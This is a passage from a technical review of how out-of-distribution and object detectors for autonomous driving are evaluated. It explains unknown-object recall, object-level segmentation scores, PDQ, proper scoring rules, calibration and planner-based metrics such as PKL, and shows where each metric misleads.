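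- The near images contain objects similar to a PASCAL-VOC class, such as zebras (similar to horses), bears (dogs) and laptops (televisions).
- The far images contain other objects that are unknown to a model trained on PASCAL-VOC.
- The farther images are for models trained on BDD100K. Everyday photographs differ so much from driving scenes that the researchers did not divide them again.

Each group has one set from MS-COCO and one from OpenImages, with 7,767 images in total. The researchers tested Faster R-CNN with and without VOS training, and two newer object detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They combined these with about a dozen OOD scores, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis, though only a few work with YOLOv8. They set each threshold to accept 95 percent of the boxes on familiar images.

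An output box matches an unknown object if their intersection over union is at least 0.5. Each labelled unknown object then has one of three outcomes. It is identified if it has a matching box and the OOD detector flags that box, mistaken if it has a matching box that the OOD detector accepts as a known class, and ignored if it has no matching box. If T, M and I are the numbers of objects with these outcomes, and F is the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unknown object, the measures are

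unknown recall = T / (T + M + I)

normalised open-set error = M / (T + M + I)

unknown precision = T / (T + F).

In the example with ten unknown objects, the object detector boxed six and the OOD detector flagged four. Unknown recall was 40 percent and the normalised open-set error was 20 percent. After the retraining, recall stayed at 40 percent and the open-set error fell to zero, but the share of ignored objects rose from 40 to 60 percent. If the OOD detector also flagged one box on an empty patch of road, unknown precision would be four in five, or 80 percent.

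### How many unknown objects the detectors found

On average, the OOD detectors identified about 14 percent of the unknown objects in the near images. In the farther images, methods that use only the object detector's internal activity identified about 9 percent, and methods that use its final outputs, alone or combined with the internal activity, identified about 3 percent. Most unknown objects were ignored in every group.

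AUROC and FPR95 gave little sign of this, with no consistent difference between near, far and farther images when averaged over the object detectors. Methods based on internal activity separated the boxes best in the farther images, and the mixed methods got worse with distance. The table shows some individual results. The LaRD and DDU scores compare the network's internal activity with its activity for familiar objects.

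| Object detector and OOD score | Test images | AUROC | OOD boxes missed | Unknown recall | Open-set error | Unknown precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | COCO, near | 0.865 | 45.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% | 75.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | COCO, near | 0.738 | 81.7% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 65.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | COCO, farther | 0.966 | 15.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| RT-DETR, DDU | COCO, near | 0.964 | 11.9% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 94.1% |
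| RT-DETR, DDU | OpenImages, farther | 0.996 | 0.6% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 12.6% |

In the last row, the OOD detector missed only 0.6 percent of the boxes on OOD images, but 85 percent of the unknown objects went unidentified, almost all because they had no matching box. The two LaRD rows have nearly the same recall, although one has an AUROC of 0.738 and the other 0.966. In the near images, the object detector boxed many of the unknown objects, but LaRD accepted most of those boxes as in-distribution. In the farther images, the object detector boxed very few of the unknown objects, and LaRD flagged nearly all of those boxes.

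The open-set error and unknown recall add up to the share of unknown objects that have a matching box. For the ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, the sum is about 5 percent for the farther images from MS-COCO and 4 percent for those from OpenImages, whichever OOD score is used. Even a perfect OOD detector could therefore identify at most about one unknown object in 20 or 25. PLUM leaves the object detector's boxes unchanged, so the same limit would apply to it on these images, however high its AUROC.

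The results also reverse a common finding from image classification, that unknown classes are hardest to detect when they resemble known ones. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the object detector to draw a box around it, which the OOD detector can then score. A spoon looks like nothing in a driving dataset, so it usually gets no box. Montoya and colleagues suggest a similar hypothesis, that the need to locate objects favours those that resemble known classes. However, these objects are also more often mistaken for known ones.

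Across all the methods, object detectors and image sets, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with the open-set error, unknown recall and a related average-precision score, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value. An engineer choosing an OOD score by AUROC alone would therefore do better than chance. Neither metric correlated with unknown precision.

Montoya and colleagues point out that the object counts depend on complete labels. MS-COCO and OpenImages label only certain kinds of object, so the photographs also contain unlabeled unknown objects. If the OOD detector correctly flags one of these, the test counts the flag as a mistake. The precision of 12.6 percent in the last row may therefore be too low. Unlabeled objects that the detector misses aren't counted at all, so the true recall could also be different. The researchers recommend reporting the object counts together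 with AUROC and FPR95, which need no labels for the unknown objects.

The counts also depend on the object detector's confidence threshold, which engineers usually choose to get the best accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would pass more unknown objects to the OOD detector, though presumably also more boxes around nothing. The measures above come from research on open-set object detection, a different approach that adds an "unknown" class to the object detector and trains it to look for unknown objects.

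The recall of 4 percent shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still overlook nearly all unknown objects. It does not mean that a vehicle would overlook 96 percent of the unknown objects on a road, because none of these images shows what a car is likely to meet, and the farther ones are everyday photographs.

### Pixels in road scenes

Semantic segmentation avoids the problem of missing boxes. The network labels every pixel, so an OOD detector can also score every pixel, including those of an object the network has not recognised. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) tests this approach on street scenes. One part adds unfamiliar objects by computer to ordinary street photographs, and another, Lost & Found, uses photographs of real small objects on the road.

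The main Fishyscapes score is average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve in much the same way as AUPR. Fishyscapes treats ROC-based metrics as unsuitable because unfamiliar pixels are so rare, but adds FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety. Unfamiliar pixels are the positive class here, so FPR95 is a false alarm rate, unlike in the VOS benchmark.

Pixel scores have a different flaw: an object's weight in the result depends on its size in the image. Suppose a pallet on the road 10 metres ahead covers 10,000 pixels. An identical pallet 100 metres ahead is a tenth as wide and a tenth as high in the image, so it covers about 100 pixels. Method A marks every pixel of the near pallet and none of the far one. Method B marks 80 percent of the pixels of each. Neither marks any road by mistake, and the pallet pixels they miss have scores distributed like those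 of ordinary road.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle pixels found | 99 percent | 80 percent |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| FPR95 (road pixels flagged) | 0 percent | 75 percent |
| Pallets found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Method A scores best on every pixel metric although it misses a pallet. At 108 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 64 metres to stop, so the far pallet is the one it could still avoid. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) makes the same criticism of pixel scores and argues that, for safety, researchers should count obstacles regardless of their distance and size in the image.

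### Matching regions

The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of score and has two tests. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images with animals, unusual vehicles and other unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Its average obstacle covers 0.10 percent of the image, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, so a few large obstacles account for a big share of the obstacle pixels.

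The object-level scores start from components, which are connected groups of pixels. Let k be the component of a real obstacle, P all the predicted components that touch it, and A the pixels of all other real obstacles. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where the vertical bars count pixels and the backslash removes the pixels in A. The obstacle counts as found if sIoU is above a limit τ and as missed otherwise. Removing A matters when obstacles are close together. If one predicted region exactly covers two neighbouring obstacles of equal size, the ordinary IoU for each is about 0.5, but the sIoU is close to 1. Chan and colleagues consider this fair because a vehicle has to know which parts of the road are blocked, not how many objects are blocking them. (Two obstacles that touch in the image also count as one.)

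For false alarms, the test takes each predicted component and calculates the share of its pixels that lie on a real obstacle. If that share is τ or less, the component is a false detection. The two counts are combined in

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false detections),

and the benchmark averages F1 over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75. In the pallet example, method A has an F1 of 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 and method B has an F1 of 1. B's sIoU is 0.8 for both pallets, so the result is the same at every τ in the range.

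The table gives some of the results for RoadObstacle21, with missed obstacles and false detections at τ = 0.25. Maximised entropy uses images of unfamiliar objects to train the network to be uncertain about them. SynBoost and image resynthesis rebuild the scene from the network's output and look for differences from the original image. Road inpainting erases patches of the road, fills them in from the surrounding surface and compares the result with the original.

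| Method | AUPR | FPR95 | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False detections | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 | 54.2% |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 133 | 352 | 40.4% |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 79 | 580 | 40.2% |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 286 | 743 | 9.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.9% | 13.1% | 293 | 1,101 | 5.5% |

Road inpainting ranks ninth of the 11 tested methods by FPR95 but missed the fewest obstacles, at 20 percent. Maximised entropy, which has by far the best FPR95, missed 35 percent, and image resynthesis, which ranks third, missed nearly three-quarters.

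The top three methods by AUPR are still the top three by average F1, in the same order. Road inpainting's low number of misses came with almost four times as many false detections as maximised entropy produced. F1 weighs a missed obstacle and a false detection equally, so it favours maximised entropy here. A manufacturer who considers a miss much worse might choose differently, but would need the separate counts to do so.

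Part of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the obstacle pixels. Chan and colleagues counted obstacles at the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 score and left out predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels. Because the F1 score is calculated over pixels, large obstacles still influence the object counts. The benchmark uses the test labels to find this threshold, which no vehicle could do, although researchers can instead submit regions they have produced in their own way.

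Like the SAFE paper, *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) argues that anyone who uses a detector has to pick a threshold, but it concludes in favour of the object-level scores rather than FPR95.

Maximised entropy produced 151 false detections in 327 images, nearly one for every two images. If ordinary driving images caused as many, a camera taking ten images a second would produce about 16,600 false obstacles an hour. Many would be the same patch of road in successive images, and a tracking system could discard those that appear only briefly. Even so, the rate would have to be far lower before the vehicle could brake for every detection.

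### Recent scores

Object-level results have improved since 2021 but are still well short of perfect. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an average F1 of 69.8 percent on RoadObstacle21 for the Mask2Anomaly method, compared with 54.2 percent in the original table. On RoadAnomaly21, the paper's own method reaches 48.7 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for the best method in 2021.

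Pixel scores can look nearly perfect by comparison. On the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.12 percent and a false positive rate of 0.06 percent, down from 2.52 percent for an earlier method. These figures don't show how many objects the method found. If 20 of 100 obstacles are large and cover 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, a detector can catch 95 percent of the pixels and miss the other 80 obstacles. *OoDDINO* does use object-level scores for its tests on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports only AUPR and FPR95 in its table of results on that benchmark's validation images.

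Researchers who work with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, count points as others count pixels. *ReinSeg* (2026) tested a method on 1,960 scans with 193,879,969 points, of which only 87,499 belonged to unfamiliar objects, an average of 45 per scan. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would add about 990 wrongly flagged points to each scan, so it helps that the paper also gives the number of flagged points behind its FPR95. A nearby object usually reflects more laser pulses than a distant one of the same size, so near objects count for more in point scores too.

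Counting obstacles makes it clearer how small the tests are. The 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 cover many thousands of pixels, but they give a method only 388 chances to miss an obstacle. Finding all of them would support a miss rate below about 0.8 percent with 95 percent confidence if they were a random sample of the obstacles on real roads, but the researchers chose the objects and photographed most of the scenes themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that readers might mistake results on their benchmark for a safety guarantee, and state that the benchmark cannot certify a system for use on the road.

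## Probability-based Detection Quality for object detectors

The counts in the previous section treat each output box as either a match or a mistake. A vehicle could also use the object detector's uncertainty. If the detector gives a 60 percent chance that a shape is a pedestrian, with a left edge that could be half a metre off, the car can slow down and leave more room. This only helps if the stated uncertainty is accurate. In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) proposed Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ), a score that takes this accuracy into account.

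### What a probabilistic object detector outputs

A probabilistic object detector outputs a probability for every known class, instead of one label with a confidence value. It represents the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box as two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, each with a mean position and a covariance matrix that describes how far the true corner may be from the mean in each direction.

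An evaluator can use the two corners to calculate the probability that a pixel lies inside the box. Suppose the position of the left edge has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the other edges are far away. The probability is then 50 percent for a pixel on the mean edge, 84 percent for one 10 pixels inside it, and 98 percent for one 20 pixels inside it.

Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, is the area under the precision-recall curve for boxes sorted by confidence, averaged over all classes and often over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) points out that confidence values only serve to sort the boxes. Halving every confidence value would therefore leave mAP unchanged. mAP also ignores the uncertainty of the box corners.

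False boxes can also leave the mAP unchanged. Hall and colleagues simulated an image with one object and a perfect box at 100 percent confidence, then added false boxes at 90 percent confidence. The mAP stayed at 100 percent however many they added.

### Calculating PDQ

PDQ starts with the spatial quality of a box, which has two parts. The foreground loss is high if the detector gives a low probability to pixels that belong to the object. The background loss is high if it gives a high probability to pixels outside the object's true box. If N is the number of pixels in the object and P(x) is the detector's probability for pixel x, then

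foreground loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(x), summed over the object's pixels

background loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(1 − P(x)), summed over pixels outside the true box

spatial quality = exp(−(foreground loss + background loss)).

Suppose a car covers 4,000 pixels and the detector assigns each a probability of 0.8. It also assigns 0.2 to 4,000 pixels outside the car's true box. The foreground and background losses are each −ln 0.8, or 0.223, so the spatial quality is exp(−0.446) = 0.64.

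The label quality is the probability that the detector gives to the object's true class. If the object is a car and the detector gives "car" a probability of 81 percent, the label quality is 0.81. The pairwise quality is the geometric mean of the spatial quality and the label quality, so it is zero if either is zero. With a spatial quality of 0.64, the pairwise quality here is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72.

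The evaluator calculates this value for every combination of a box and a real object in the image, and then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. There is no minimum IoU. A box and an object match if their pairwise quality is above zero, even slightly. Any object left over is missed and any box left over is spurious. Over a whole test set,

PDQ = sum of the pairwise qualities / (matches + missed objects + spurious boxes).

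If the image also shows a pedestrian that the detector misses, and the detector draws a box on an empty wall, the score for the frame is 0.72 / 3 = 0.24. With only the missed pedestrian or only the spurious box, it would be 0.36. The score is the same whether the pedestrian is five metres in front of the car or on a distant pavement.

PDQ also gives objects equal weight regardless of size. Hall and colleagues simulated a detector that perfectly detected the one large object in an image but missed the two-by-two-pixel objects they added around the edge. Nine such misses lower PDQ from 1 to 0.1. Equal weighting avoids the bias of pixel scores towards large, near obstacles, but it means that a tiny object at the edge of the image counts as much as a child in the road.

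### The original comparison

Hall and colleagues tested object detectors on 5,000 MS-COCO photographs. Two of them output spatial uncertainty. MC-Dropout SSD runs the SSD network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the boxes vary. ProbFRCNN is a Faster R-CNN that measures the spread of the near-duplicate boxes that detectors normally discard. The table gives results for boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, except in the fourth row, where the minimum is 0.05.

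| Object detector | mAP | PDQ | Spatial quality | Label quality | Objects missed | Spurious boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbFRCNN | 35.5% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 90.7% | 36% | 10,016 |
| MC-Dropout SSD | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 71% | 2,165 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 88.2% | 33% | 20,444 |
| Faster R-CNN, limit 0.05 | 39.0% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 74.4% | 19% | 130,009 |
| YOLOv3 | 29.7% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 53% | 7,728 |
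| SSD | 15.0% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 80.2% | 76% | 4,746 |

The two probabilistic detectors have mAP close to that of the conventional versions of the same networks, but their PDQ is two to three times as high, mostly because their spatial quality is better. YOLOv3 has the best label quality and the worst spatial quality, a difference that mAP doesn't show.

The conventional detectors' low scores depend partly on an arbitrary constant. These detectors give no probability for individual pixels, so Hall and colleagues assigned almost 1 to pixels inside a box and 10⁻¹⁴ to those outside. If a box misses 10 percent of an object's pixels, its spatial quality can be at most 0.04. With 10⁻⁷ instead, the limit would be 0.20. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) still applies the pairwise score to conventional detectors with a fixed constant of this kind, but describes the result as an approximation.

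MC-Dropout SSD scores higher on PDQ than the conventional Faster R-CNN, although it missed 71 percent of the objects and Faster R-CNN missed 33 percent. It scores higher because it produces fewer spurious boxes and estimates uncertainty more accurately for the objects it finds. Lowering Faster R-CNN's confidence threshold to 0.05 reduced its misses to 19 percent, but its PDQ fell by almost two-thirds because of the extra spurious boxes. This is worrying for a safety case, because a manufacturer who chose by PDQ alone could end up with a detector that overlooks twice as many objects. Hall and colleagues intend PDQ to complement mAP rather than replace it.

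### Raising PDQ without better uncertainty

*The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), a competition on simulated images, ranked entries by PDQ. In *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection*, Ammirato and Berg (2019) describe coming second with a conventional detector, mainly by editing its output. They discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5 and set every remaining confidence to 1.0. In validation tests, PDQ was 6.5 percent when the boxes had no spatial uncertainty. It rose to 16.4 percent when they gave each corner a variance proportional to the box's size, and to 18.1 percent when they also shrank every box by a tenth.

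None of these changes gave the detector any information about which of its boxes were doubtful. Ammirato and Berg remark that setting every confidence to 1.0 seems contrary to the spirit of PDQ, since it makes the confidence values even less meaningful than before.

A detector can raise its score by overstating its confidence because label quality only counts for matched boxes. Suppose a box has a 70 percent chance of containing a car and a 30 percent chance of containing nothing, and its spatial quality is 1 if the car is there. If there is a car, the pairwise quality is √0.7 = 0.84 with a calibrated label probability of 0.7, and 1 with a label probability of 1.0. If there is no car, the box is spurious and counts equally against the detector in both cases, so overstating the confidence never lowers the score.

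### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, define it for scores where lower is better. If events follow the distribution p*, and S(q, p*) is the average score for predicting q, then the rule is proper if

S(p*, p*) ≤ S(q, p*) for every q.

No prediction scores better on average than the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For the doubtful car, a stated probability of 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A stated probability of 1.0 gives 0.30, which is worse.

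Harakeh and Waslander recommend the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood for class probabilities. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a prediction of 1.0 that turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty. For box positions, they recommend the negative log-likelihood together with the energy score, which has no connection with the OOD score of the same name. If z is the true box, and Z and Z′ are two boxes drawn at random from the predicted distribution, the energy score is

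E‖Z − z‖ − ½ E‖Z − Z′‖,

where E is the average over many draws and the bars measure distance. The negative log-likelihood only uses the probability density at the true box, whereas the energy score also gives credit for probability placed close to it.

They also argue that PDQ's spatial quality is not proper, using an example with one true box and three predictions of identical uncertainty. The first prediction is 15 pixels too small on every side, the second 15 pixels too large and the third 14 pixels too large. Both recommended rules give the best score to the third prediction, which has the smallest error, but spatial quality is highest for the first, at 51.9 percent against 50.0. This may help explain why shrinking the boxes worked in the competition. The example does not prove the claim, though, because a proper rule only has to give the true distribution the best score on average,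 so two proper rules can rank the same predictions differently in a single case. Harakeh and Waslander found such differences between their own two rules. The incentive to overstate label probabilities is stronger evidence against PDQ, because it concerns the average score.

In their main experiment, they modified three object detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, to predict uncertainty for the box corners, and trained each with different scoring rules. Training with the negative log-likelihood made DETR and RetinaNet predict high uncertainty even for accurate boxes. Training with the energy score instead reduced the calibration error of the box positions from 0.051 to 0.007 for DETR and from 0.024 to 0.006 for RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN had an error of about 0.005 with either rule.

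Class and position probabilities became less accurate as image corruption increased. The predicted uncertainty of spurious boxes was highest on OOD images, so it gives some information about whether an image is unfamiliar. No single scoring rule captured everything, so Harakeh and Waslander advise reporting several, separately for correct boxes, badly placed boxes and spurious boxes.

Harakeh and Waslander leave missed objects out of these groups because, they argue, a probabilistic analysis would add nothing to earlier work on that kind of error. A detector could therefore stop outputting boxes for half of the pedestrians without getting a worse result on the remaining boxes. PDQ has faults, but the detector's PDQ score would fall in this case.

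*Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) offers a way to combine the two advantages. The detector must output a probability distribution over sets of objects, and its score is the negative log-likelihood of the true set, including any objects the detector missed. The score still treats a pedestrian in the lane the same as one behind a fence.

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that PDQ only works for boxes in a flat image and has no straightforward extension to three dimensions. This also limits its practical use in driving, because a planner needs the uncertainty in metres to decide whether to brake.

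### Self-aware object detection

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) combines uncertainty with the decision to reject an image. Its self-aware detector must reject scenes it cannot handle, output well-calibrated confidence values for the others, and keep working when conditions change.

Confidence values are calibrated if they match precision, so that 80 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), sorts the boxes into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and precision, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 600 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 percent of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.5 and 50 percent are correct. The D-ECE is then 0.6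 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Oksuz and colleagues use a stricter version, LaECE, in which confidence has to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80 percent of the boxes in a group are correct with an average IoU of 0.75, their confidence should be 0.6.

To decide whether to reject an image, the detector averages the uncertainty, 1 minus confidence, of its three most confident boxes. The researchers set the threshold without collecting OOD images by blacking out the objects in ordinary validation images and using the results as unfamiliar examples. For driving, they trained detectors on nuImages and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K, copies of those images corrupted at three strengths, and 110,000 OOD images, such as everyday photographs and pictures of house numbers. The detector should accept the ordinary and moderately corrupted images and reject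 the OOD ones, but it may reject the most strongly corrupted images without penalty.

They combine the results in three steps:

- Balanced Accuracy measures how well the detector accepts familiar images and rejects OOD ones.
- In-Distribution Quality (IDQ) is the harmonic mean of 1 − LaECE and 1 − LRP. LRP is an error measure for accuracy that counts missed objects, spurious boxes and poor overlap. The researchers calculate IDQ once for ordinary images and once for corrupted ones.
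- Detection Awareness Quality (DAQ) is the harmonic mean of Balanced Accuracy and the two IDQ values. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low.

The table shows the driving results for Faster R-CNN and another object detector, ATSS.

| Object detector | Balanced Accuracy | LaECE | LRP | LRP, corrupted images | DAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 91.0% | 9.5% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 43.0% |
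| ATSS | 85.8% | 8.8% | 71.5% | 81.5% | 44.7% |

ATSS has the better DAQ, although it is worse at identifying which images to reject. If a safety argument relies on rejection, the separate results matter more, because the combined score would favour the wrong detector. Oksuz and colleagues consider even the best scores low enough that using such detectors in safety-critical applications requires extra care.

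Like PDQ, DAQ also counts missed objects and spurious boxes equally. The value 1 − LRP is the sum of the matched boxes' overlap qualities divided by the total number of matches, missed objects and spurious boxes, which is the PDQ formula with a different measure of quality.

Rejecting whole images can miss unknown objects on ordinary streets. Suppose a camera image shows three clearly visible cars, each detected with 95 percent confidence, and an unknown object in the lane. The three most confident boxes are the cars, so the image's uncertainty is 0.05 even if the detector gives the object a less confident box or none at all. A test with house numbers or everyday photographs as OOD images would not reveal this problem.

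*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applies the idea to degraded images but scores its monitor by AUROC, so the result again involves no threshold. Confidence alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.78, and the paper notes that this signal depends on the detector still producing stable boxes.

### Correcting confidence after training

Calibration appeals to manufacturers because they can improve it without retraining the object detector. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) explains that engineers can no longer change a driving model once they have tuned and tested it for safety. A correction function can still convert the model's confidence scores into more accurate ones.

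In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues compared such corrections with methods that change the training. They used isotonic regression, which learns from labelled validation images how often boxes at each confidence level are right, then corrects the confidences without reversing their order. On MS-COCO, it cut the D-ECE of a DETR-type detector from 12.8 to 1.3 percent, while the best training method reached 8.7 percent. When they fitted the correction on a different photograph collection, the D-ECE was 14.2 percent, worse than with no correction.

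A detector can also stay well calibrated while its detections get worse, so checking calibration alone can miss the decline. Kuzucu and colleagues calibrated a detector for Cityscapes and tested it on ordinary and foggy images. The gap between confidence and IoU was 9.0 percent on ordinary images and 10.0 percent on foggy ones, but LRP error rose from 56.8 to 69.5 percent in the fog.

Calibration scores are also easy to distort by changing which boxes count. Oksuz and colleagues padded each image's output with one-pixel, zero-confidence boxes. Because these boxes are always wrong, zero confidence makes them perfectly calibrated, so they lowered the average calibration error without changing average precision. If six real boxes have an error of 20 percent, adding 94 such boxes reduces the average to 1.2 percent. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore measure calibration and accuracy on the same boxes,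 at a threshold chosen for each detector on validation images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, cites their criticism that the usual pairing of D-ECE and average precision neglects missed objects.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence scores of three-dimensional driving detectors under changing conditions. A standard correction treats every box the same way, even in heavy rain or snow. Theirs also depends on how closely the network's internal activity for a box resembles its activity for correct detections in training. This similarity is an OOD score, used here to adjust a box's confidence rather than to flag an input. They report better calibration than standard corrections on both familiar and changed data, for a camera detector and a LiDAR detector.

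The benchmark also tests the stated uncertainty of a box's position and size. If the true position falls within the detector's 90 percent intervals only 60 percent of the time, the intervals are too narrow. But this test uses only boxes that match a real object.

The same limitation applies to stronger guarantees. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) widens predicted boxes by margins calculated from errors on held-out labelled images. If each of the four coordinates has at most probability α of falling outside its margin, the whole box covers the object with probability at least 1 − 4α. An α of 2.5 percent therefore gives at least 90 percent coverage, provided new images resemble the held-out ones.

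### From calibrated confidence to a count of errors

Calibration results help support one claim in a safety case, that the rest of the vehicle can rely on the detector's stated uncertainty. For example, if a planner brakes for any pedestrian detected with more than 30 percent confidence, a 30 percent score has to mean the same thing in the vehicle as it did in the tests.

Calibrated confidence scores can be used to estimate how many boxes are wrong. A detector that processes 36,000 camera images an hour and outputs five boxes per image produces 180,000 boxes an hour. If their average confidence is 95 percent and the calibration is perfect, about 9,000 are wrong. This estimate is coarse, because an average calibration gap of 1.3 percentage points could shift it by up to 2,340 boxes an hour. It also doesn't separate hazardous errors from harmless ones.

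The estimate also leaves out missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues compared 14 detectors, and Co-DETR had the best calibration. At its chosen thresholds, 89.9 percent of its boxes were correct, but it found only 77.3 percent of the objects in the MS-COCO test.

To cover missed objects, a detector would have to output the probability that a region of the road is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors output no such probability, so there is nothing to calibrate. With confidence values as a substitute, a correction reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one fixed size, but the error returned to about its uncorrected level for regions of other sizes. A car needs this probability for the whole stretch of lane it is about to enter, and the size of that stretch in the image changes with speed and distance.

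## Deciding which missed objects are hazardous

PDQ and DAQ do not measure how dangerous each missed object is. An evaluator can account for this by running a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, with and without the detector's errors. Another option is to weight each object by its distance and motion.

### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) took the first approach in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, which proposed Planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner is a neural network that receives a top-down view of the map and the outlines of nearby objects over the past two seconds. It predicts the probability that the vehicle will be in each 30-centimetre square around its present position at a series of moments over about the next four seconds. They trained it on 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes, a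 collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, so it predicts where human drivers would go.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The planner runs on the true, hand-labelled objects and produces a distribution P of future positions.
2. It runs again on the objects that the detector found and produces a distribution Q.
3. For each future moment, the evaluator calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), over all positions x. PKL is the sum over the moments.

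Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane and the vehicle can only stop or drive on. When the detector finds the pedestrian, the planner gives a 90 percent chance of stopping and a 10 percent chance of driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian, these chances become 10 and 90 percent, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the chance of stopping might change from 90 to 89 percent, and the divergence is only 0.0005. Perfect detection gives a PKL of 0.

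Philion and colleagues tested PKL by deleting five vehicles from each scene. The PKL score worsened when the deleted vehicles were close or fast, while the benchmark's usual score hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections on which the two scores disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 answers about 75 scenes, 79 percent agreed with PKL, though some comments suggested that some people had not understood the task.

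Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to all the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. The correlation between the PKL and mAP rankings was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. The choice of metric therefore matters most when a manufacturer is comparing good detectors.

Unlike AUROC and mAP, PKL requires an evaluator to fix the confidence threshold before running the planner, which is an advantage for a safety case. For one entry, PKL was 0.65 at the thresholds that gave the best F1 score. It rose to 2.02 when Guo and colleagues lowered the threshold for cars to 0.1, which added false boxes, and to 3.60 when they raised it to 0.9, which removed detections of real cars.

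These figures are medians over single frames. Guo and colleagues chose medians to limit the influence of outliers, but in a safety case the outliers may be the errors that matter. A detector could make a catastrophic error in one frame in a hundred and barely change the median. At night, one detector's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, possibly because the streets were emptier and planning was easier. The better median doesn't rule out a few worse errors at night.

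### The object criticality model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use geometry instead of a planner. Their object criticality model assumes that the vehicle and the object will both keep their present speed and direction. It then calculates three values: the distance d between them now, the closest distance r that they will reach, and the time t until they reach it. An engineer sets a limit for each, and the model converts the values into scores between 0 and 1:

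κ_d = max(0, 1 − d²/D_max²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − r²/R_max²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − t²/T_max²)

The object's weight, or criticality, is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

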